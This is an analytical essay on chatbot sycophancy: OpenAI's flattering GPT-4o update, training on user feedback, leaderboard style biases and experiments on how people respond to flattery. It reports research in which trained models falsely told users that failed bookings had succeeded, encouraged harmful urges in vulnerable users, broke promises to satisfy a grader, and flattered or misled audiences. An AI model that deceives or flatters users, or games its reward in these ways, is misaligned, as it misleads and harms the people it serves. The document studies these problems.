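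The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If people give a thumbs-up to praise during training, they will probably also like it during a trial. Choosing among candidate models by A/B test can increase flattery even when training uses no user feedback. If five candidates differ slightly in how much they flatter, and users return most to the most flattering one, the company will pick it and build the next update on it.

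Going back to GG didn't remove the problem. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, weeks before HH existed, Altman had also begun receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In its first post, OpenAI said the restored model had "more balanced behavior", which may have been true only in comparison with HH.

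The company promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good, and to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback. The second promise is harder to keep because a reward signal has to score individual replies, and Han and colleagues found that slow outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts are.

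### Local user preference optimization

User approval had shaped GPT‑4o well before HH. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey, traced the model's popularity to training on user signals. ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on the answers they chose. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

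People who worked on GPT‑4o told Schechner and colleagues that early versions trained heavily on user feedback did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked these versions far more than expected, including on a public leaderboard. Some staff warned that relying too much on user feedback could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using it in later updates.

OpenAI's internal dashboards also showed more daily users. One unnamed person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump, well beyond statistical significance, but gave no figure. ChatGPT was also growing fast for many reasons. The HH trial is better evidence that this kind of training brings people back, because OpenAI compared HH with other versions at the same time. However, OpenAI has not published the size of that difference either.

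### Code Orange and code red

The newspapers' accounts of the HH decision mention pressure to grow, but not a rival product that OpenAI was trying to match. Turley explicitly cited competition in October 2025, when he declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". By then GPT‑5, a less validating model, had replaced GPT‑4o as the default, and some users had protested that it was cold. Turley wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

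Schechner and colleagues reported that OpenAI had declared another code orange that spring to deal with sycophancy. The two declarations came within about six months of each other, and the other one was a response to a chatbot that didn't please people enough.

On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" as Google's new Gemini 3 drew attention away from ChatGPT. Google had declared its own three years earlier, after ChatGPT appeared, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). In a memo, Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). An Associated Press report in Newsday listed speed, reliability and personalisation among the improvements he wanted.

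The Journal reported that Altman told staff to improve the model through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that OpenAI had partly blamed for HH seven months earlier. According to the newspaper, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the higher engagement.

These messages are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders wanted more people to use ChatGPT every day, felt more urgency because of rivals, and saw user signals as a way to achieve this. Delaying advertising also suggests that in December they cared more about keeping users than about immediate income. However, the quotations are short and reached the public through employees and reporters, so the leaders may have asked for limits in parts of the memos that weren't quoted.

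No one asks for flattery in the published quotations. "Better use of user signals" might mean giving them more weight, or it might mean filtering out the ratings that reward empty praise. The messages also can't show that ChatGPT became more sycophantic afterwards, which would require testing the models from before and after. Nor do they show that competition created the practice, because OpenAI was already training on user preferences when GPT‑4o came out in May 2024. A monopolist that wanted to grow could have done the same, as in the flattery game when praise attracts new users.

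OpenAI says its aim is "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The company also told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances feedback with expert review and safety checks.

Return visits suggest that a tool is useful, since few people go back to one that keeps failing them, but they have the same weakness that Kleinberg and colleagues found in engagement generally. OpenAI's own research gave it some reason for caution. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

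Training on user signals need not reward flattery if the company combines them with other evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* describes a router, the part of ChatGPT that selects which model answers a question. OpenAI trains the router on measured correctness as well as on which answers users prefer and when they switch models. A user who switches models after a bad answer gives the company useful information that has little to do with praise.

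### How much sycophancy comes from approval

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it when they rate answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had a language model label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views, and then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also rewarded truthfulness.

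They then looked at the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The agreeing answer came out ahead much less often when the correction included an explanation, but it still scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback towards what users hoped to hear and repeated their mistakes. Yet when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from another model, two forms of sycophancy declined. The same reward model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the starting model and the method.

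Newer work also finds that human feedback rewards flattery less than the usual explanation implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often appeared where agreement was appropriate. An assistant trained on those cases would agree more often with people who are right, which isn't sycophancy.

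Much of the sycophancy may come from stages of training before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. They tested whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it level or lowered it in the other five.

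For one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 80% to 82% during preference training, then to 94% in a later stage that rewarded answers a computer could check and used no user feedback. However, all three models gave up correct answers less often after fine-tuning than before.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may deserve more blame than users' tastes. That seems right for the models they tested, but those models had at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and their developers did not retrain them on live reactions from hundreds of millions of people. The results explain why a chatbot might flatter before anyone rates it, but they do less to explain why HH flattered more than GG, since OpenAI had added a feedback signal between the two.

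### Models that learn whom to please

An average score can hide how a model treats a few users. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the booking system failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of the trip.

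In another setting, simulated users described harmful urges to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An A/B test of such a model would show that both kinds of user were satisfied.

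The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests. Mixing safety examples into the training helped little, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, and in some settings Williams and colleagues had designed their reactions to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't establish how common such manipulation would be in a real product. It does show that ratings from a small minority of users can be enough to produce it when the model can distinguish those users from the rest.

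Recent models may also learn, more generally, to work out what the scoring system rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on abilities and left out safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the scoring system rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

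Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. Early in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed would score well.

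In other coding tests, the documents described a grader and a user with conflicting preferences on small matters of style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. The later versions increasingly followed the grader. A model like this would flatter users if it had learned that the grader rewards flattery, but might contradict them if it had learned that the grader rewards correctness instead. Højmark and colleagues did not test flattery, though. They also note that a model may reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training but, in ordinary conversation, rely on simpler habits of satisfying users.

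## How leaderboards and audience votes reward style

Companies usually keep data on their own users private, so OpenAI can't train on what Meta's users like. A public leaderboard gives them all the same voters to please. The best-known one started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

Visitors to Arena type a message, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, published by Arena, explains that they learn the models' names only after voting. Brand loyalty therefore shouldn't sway voters much. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method similar to the Elo rating.

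Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. LMArena tells visitors that their votes have changed how companies train models and which ones they release. LMArena has an interest in making this claim, but if it is true, the leaderboard could make rival chatbots more alike even if no company copies another, as in Hotelling's model. When voters like long answers with headings, every company that wants a high rank has a reason to train its models to write them.

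### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024, GPT‑4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. Style was part of the reason, according to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group behind the leaderboard. The usual calculation gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS added differences in length, headings, bold text and lists:

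log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + (effect of length × difference in length) + …

The calculation estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the calculation attributes that advantage to length rather than to the models' strengths. LMSYS measured each difference relative to the two answers' total, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

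Length had about eight times the effect of lists, the next most important feature. Correcting for style separated three models that had tied for sixth place:

| Model | Original rank | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT‑4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT‑4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok‑2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The correction may go too far, because some longer answers are better. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer longer and more accurate.

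In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the correction. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, though only 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is because some users ask a chatbot to roast them.

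Those win rates could be misleading if better models are also more cheerful. After LMArena accounted for the models' strength and formatting, a positive tone still helped, but far less than length did. The number of emoji made almost no difference. With the new correction, xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

LMArena told its classifier to ignore what the user had written, so the correction can't account for answers that agree with the user too readily. If voters prefer the model that calls a user's idea for a soup café brilliant, some of that preference still counts as the model's strength.

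### The traits that voters choose

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, examined a longer list of traits in 10,000 English conversations from the leaderboard. For each pair of answers, a language model picked the one that showed more of a trait, such as confidence. The researchers then compared its picks with the voters' choices and calculated

strength = κ × relevance

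Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait. Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, which here is 50%, so κ = (agreement − 0.5)/0.5. If one answer is more verbose in 80% of pairs and voters choose it in 60% of those, κ is 0.2 and the strength is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which matches the figure reported for verbosity.

Structured formatting scored 0.17, factual correctness 0.11, and confident statements 0.10. Voters tended to reject answers that were concise (−0.09), evasive (−0.07) or more open about their limits and uncertainty (−0.05). They also slightly disfavoured answers that ended with a follow-up question (−0.03), so these votes give companies little reason to add endings meant to prolong a conversation.

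Voters' tastes varied by task, and they preferred concise answers for professional emails. In another dataset, experts favoured verbosity somewhat less than other people did, and GPT‑4 Turbo favoured it slightly more than either group when acting as a judge. A company that replaces expert raters with a model could therefore end up with wordier answers.

Models differed considerably in 2025 despite the shared leaderboard. Findeis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much wordier than GPT‑4o and used more bold text, while GPT‑5 was more concise and plainer than GPT‑4o.

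### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by Willison, said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta described this version as "optimized for conversationality," according to AI News, and it was not the one people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

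LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons involving the experimental version. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said Meta should have made clear that the model was customised for human preference. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the downloadable version and compared the answers. The experimental version was more verbose (strength 0.97, where 1 is the maximum), used more bold and italics (0.96) and sounded more enthusiastic (0.95).

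Correcting for length and formatting lowered the experimental version only to fifth place, so those features probably explain just part of the gap. Enthusiasm, which the correction didn't cover, may explain some of the rest. Ranks also exaggerate small differences in score, and The Decoder noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Second place still overstated Maverick's general ability. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranked the model 15th of 101 at release on an index of capabilities.

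The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The episode also hurt Meta's credibility. Fortune (2026) mentioned the manipulated results when the company launched its next model, Muse Spark, a year later. Meta had clearly worked to suit the voters' taste, but it released a plainer model, so the case is weaker evidence that the leaderboard changed the chatbots people use.

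### Testing many versions in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private models on the leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. A company could test many versions this way and publish only the best score.

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates a model's rating even when the versions tested are identical, because every score contains some luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test in which researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose the higher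 score benefits from the noise.

LMArena's better argument is that new votes soon correct a lucky early score. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as more votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that those numbers depended on how much variation between versions they had assumed.

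New votes don't remove the advantage of picking a version that voters actually prefer. Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, although the margins of error overlapped slightly. A company can therefore use private tests to choose a personality, much as OpenAI used an A/B test in April 2025. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. For personality, it is a benefit only if the answers people prefer at first sight are also the ones that serve them best.

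Entering more models also gives a company more visitor messages to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data. In their experiment, training on a mix with 70% leaderboard data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that a language model, not people, had judged that test.

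Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. AI companies are among the leaderboard's paying customers, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*. LMArena said that after heavy private testing, it would label scores provisional until enough new votes came in. Arena's 2026 policy still lets every company test several versions of a model before release.

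### Models trained to win an audience

Leaderboard voters usually judge answers to their own questions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead studied models that learn to persuade an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3‑8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

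For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT‑4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They used GPT‑4o to check the results for misleading sales claims and other harms.

The paper's summary reports 6.3% more sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split against the untrained model, so a 7.5% gain means the trained model won 57.5% of comparisons. The sales and election pairs each combine figures from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point sales gain, misleading claims rose by 5.7%, not 14%.

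The table groups results by run and uses the method that included the audience's comments. "Invented figures" are numbers that did not appear in the source, which is how El and Zou measured disinformation.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
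| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language and encouragement of unsafe acts also increased in both models. The largest percentage rise started from a very low level, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate by the disinformation measure even though they won more often. That measure is narrow enough that one post counted as disinformation because it gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

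The audience was also artificial, and its members included film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou instead described the audience by age, education and income, misleading sales claims and populist language still increased. Invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

People shared some of the simulated audience's taste. In 925 choices between product descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time. But they didn't buy anything, so they never found out that a phone case wasn't made of the promised material. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can check claims and punish made-up ones.

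The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can make a model less truthful even when no one asks for that. It is weaker evidence about competition between companies, because the model learned from choices between its own drafts and no rival adapted in response.

### The ranking in late 2026

Scores at the top of the general ranking are now very close. For the week of 16–22 November 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. By the Elo formula, Gemini 4 Carbon would win only about 53% of votes between the two. Fable 5.2 tied with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because its improvements don't show in ordinary chats or because Anthropic gives these votes little weight in training.

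Outsiders can't easily tell how much the ranking influences companies' decisions. Companies still enter new models, including three from Google and Anthropic that week. But Arena's *How It Works* page now lists separate rankings for agents (models that carry out tasks with many steps), web development and other work, and the leaders differ. In the previous week's results, IT之家 described Google as leading the general ranking and Anthropic as keeping its position in agents and web development. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked Chinese model for web development but scored slightly below the company's older Kimi K3 in the general ranking.

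A company whose chatbot ranks twentieth for conversation can still point to a good result in Arena's agent ranking. That ranking also reflects users' preferences, but someone who asked for a working website can check whether it works.

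## What people prefer when a chatbot flatters them

People like an answer for many reasons, so votes and hearts can't show how much flattery contributes. Experiments can, because researchers can change how much a chatbot agrees and keep the rest the same. In these experiments, most people prefer agreement to criticism when they discuss their own lives. But in the one experiment that used more flattery than ordinary chatbots do, people liked it slightly less.

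### Agreement compared with criticism

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. Their measure was

endorsement rate = answers that affirm the user's action / (answers that affirm it + answers that reject it)

It leaves out neutral answers and those that affirm the action only by implication.

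| Messages sent to the models | Human rate | Average model rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | no comparison | 47% |

The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, with the missing human rate in the last row treated as zero. If so, "49% more often" understates the difference for ordinary advice, where the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

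The human comparison is not neutral, however. The advice came from Reddit users and professional columnists, who may be harsher than a friend. The human rate of 0% is a result of the researchers keeping only posts where the verdict had gone against the writer. The rates also count only answers that clearly affirmed or rejected the user's action. On the advice questions, a typical model gave such an answer in only 885 of 3,027 cases, although the researchers found the same pattern when they counted the remaining answers in other ways. They ran these tests in 2025 on models such as GPT‑5, GPT‑4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the rates may not apply to current models.

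Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had blamed them, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how average ratings changed when the reply or chatbot was sycophantic.

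| Rating | First experiment (imagined dispute) | Third experiment (real conflict) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |

The last row shows how likely participants said they were to use the model again for similar questions. The researchers did not check whether they later did. In the live chats, the difference was about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, which is a reason to expect more return visits but not enough to estimate how many.

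For the study's live chats, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Participants may therefore have been put off by the hostile chatbot more than they were drawn to the flattering one. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, but add that participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

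In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots with the same instructions on tone. One agreed with the user, one stayed impartial and one raised objections. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people tended to say it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the one that raised objections were more likely to say its advice was objective.

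This is better evidence that people prefer agreement, because participants had tried a reasonable alternative. But 45% still chose a chatbot that didn't take their side, which is a large market for a rival company.

### Users who expect flattery

Flattery should mislead people less if they know to expect it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much to give a stranger and what someone's tax bill would be. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, for others with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, and for the rest they had no chatbot.

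The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Yet chatting with the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, nearly all of this narrowing disappeared, but the gap was no wider than it would have been without any chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

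The authors explain the result with a simple model. The chatbot has some evidence about the best choice, but it shifts its answer by an amount β towards the user's leaning. The user expects a shift of b and subtracts it. She then averages the result with her own opinion, giving the advice a weight w between 0 and 1. If two users with opposite leanings start a distance D apart, advice changes that distance by

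w × [2(β − b) − D]

Suppose the owner of the soup café wants to put $30,000 into it and her sceptical brother would risk only $10,000. The chatbot's evidence supports $20,000, but it flatters each of them by moving its suggestion $4,000 toward what they want, so it tells her $24,000 and him $16,000. If both expect exactly this much flattery, they can correct for it and work out the $20,000 figure. With w = 0.5, each then moves halfway to $20,000, so she settles on $25,000 and he settles on $15,000, which halves the gap between them.

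If neither user expects flattery, they take the suggestions at face value and settle on $27,000 and $13,000, which still moves them closer together, but by less. In this example, naive users would move apart only if the chatbot flattered each of them by more than $10,000.

The experiment can't show how common each kind of user is, because the gap can narrow even among naive users. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, as the model predicts if experience teaches people to discount flattery. But the weekly users also found the chats more useful, so they may have converged more because they gave the advice more weight.

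People seem to discount flattery less in personal disputes. In a preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot often called it objective, fair or honest, and those who talked to a critical one did so at about the same rate. Someone arguing with her sister has no correct answer to check the chatbot's against, and she has usually told it only her side of the story.

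Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people wanted more flattery. After each chat, participants said whether they would like the same chatbot again, knowing that the answer would count for 1% of them. About 65% said yes. Extra flattery lowered this share by 1.5 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. It also slightly lowered ratings of usefulness and enjoyment, and those results were statistically stronger. Replacing GPT‑4o with the newer GPT‑5.2 raised the share who wanted the same chatbot again by more than 5 points. In this experiment, a company would have gained more by improving the model than by making it more flattering.

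These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because the two studies compared different amounts of flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared support with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a supportive chatbot with an even more supportive one. People may want moderate agreement and dislike both extremes. The topic probably matters too. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could earn money from a good decision, and they chatted about things like lottery tickets and tax brackets, which have little to do with whether someone is a good person.

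If users want only moderate agreement, companies competing for them would have no reason to keep increasing it. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for such an increase in 102 other models from 17 companies, including some from September 2026. All of the models raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance had not grown on average since 2024. That is evidence against a steady increase in flattery, at least in advice of this kind. However, the researchers queried the models directly, using a system prompt they had written themselves, so they would have missed changes that companies made through the hidden instructions or memory in their apps.

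### How users detect flattery

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied complaints and praise on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. They searched for words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

Many users recognized flattery by its stock phrases, such as an opening line that called an ordinary question beautiful. Others tested for it, including a startup founder who proposed ideas he knew were bad and had ChatGPT support them all. Some people pretended to be the other person in a story, asked the same question with the opposite slant, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini to see whether they were more critical.

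When users noticed the flattery, some wrote custom instructions asking for criticism or learned to skim past the compliments, and many switched to a rival chatbot. One person gave up a project after discovering that the praise that had encouraged it was empty. Others defended the flattery, and some said it had helped them through trauma or loneliness when nobody else would listen.

The researchers estimated that 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 10% expressed positive feelings about it. These shares are rough because the team counted emotional words, a method that misses some sarcasm. They also cover only people who chose to discuss the subject. Users who enjoy the praise without noticing that it is empty would have no reason to post about it, so their number can't be estimated from the forum.

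### Whether warmth makes a chatbot less accurate

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that it is hard for a company to please people with a kinder manner without also changing the content of its chatbot's answers. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT‑4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT‑4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

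The paper's summary gives error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, but the average increase was smaller and depended on what else the user had written.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| A plain question | 7.4 points |
| A question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A question with a false belief | 11 points |
| A question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

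In a typical example, a user asked for the capital of France and added, "I think the answer is London." Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with such false beliefs. Nearly all of them scored as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

Any retraining can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. This suggests that warmth caused most of the damage. Telling models to be warm in a system prompt, without retraining them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

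Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disputed that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on almost 16,000 conversations from the same source, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. The original replies often did at least as much damage as the warm ones. For example, a Llama model's score on school mathematics problems fell by 14 points after training on the original replies but rose by 2 after training on the warm ones. They blamed the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

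Both results can be right. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, which may have made their models forget more. The difference in size doesn't explain why cold training on the smaller set did so little harm.

Shi and colleagues also built two versions of a smaller training set from material closer to the tests. In the first, every reply was warm. The second matched the tone to the task, with direct replies about mathematics, firm replies to users' false claims, and warm replies only for emotional support. Most scores fell much less than before. But uniform warmth still lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model's answers stay the same under pressure. When the tone suited the task, two models lost 6 and 8 points on that test and the third gained 20.

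Matching the tone to the task therefore seems to remove much of the harm from warmth, but it didn't eliminate sycophancy. With matching, the Llama model resisted the user's opinion in only 9.6% of answers, up from 3.7%. The link between warmth and agreement also varies by model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 fairly small models personas with different degrees of agreeableness. More agreeable personas were more sycophantic in nine of the models but moderately less so in GPT‑OSS 20B.

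A single reply can be both warm and critical. *FIGS* (2026) used 50 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair shared a kind opening sentence and the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion supported by the facts and the other simply agreed with the user. The paper also gives examples of warm replies that an existing test had wrongly marked as sycophantic. One sympathised with a recruiter in an awkward position and then told them that calling a candidate a "shoo-in" had done real harm. Some studies may overstate the downsides of warmth by counting kindness as flattery.

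But a company might gain little from warmth alone. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave half of the replies a friendly, human tone and the other half a machine-like one. The tone made no clear difference to how people judged the dispute or whether they intended to return, while the chatbot's agreement with them changed both.

### From one conversation to months of use

Most of these studies measured what people thought within minutes of an answer, but a chatbot company earns money over months. In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had no chatbot, and the others discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them.

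People with the agreeing chatbot felt more understood than the other groups from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations. They also continued to rate their conversations as more helpful. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

But people with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They spent no less time with others. They seem to have been less satisfied because they no longer found their friends much more understanding than the chatbot. Participants talked to the chatbot on a set schedule, so the experiment shows that they kept liking the flattery, but not that they would have returned for it unprompted.

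People returned more often to the flattering GPT‑4o update in OpenAI's A/B test, though the company tested the whole update and not flattery alone.

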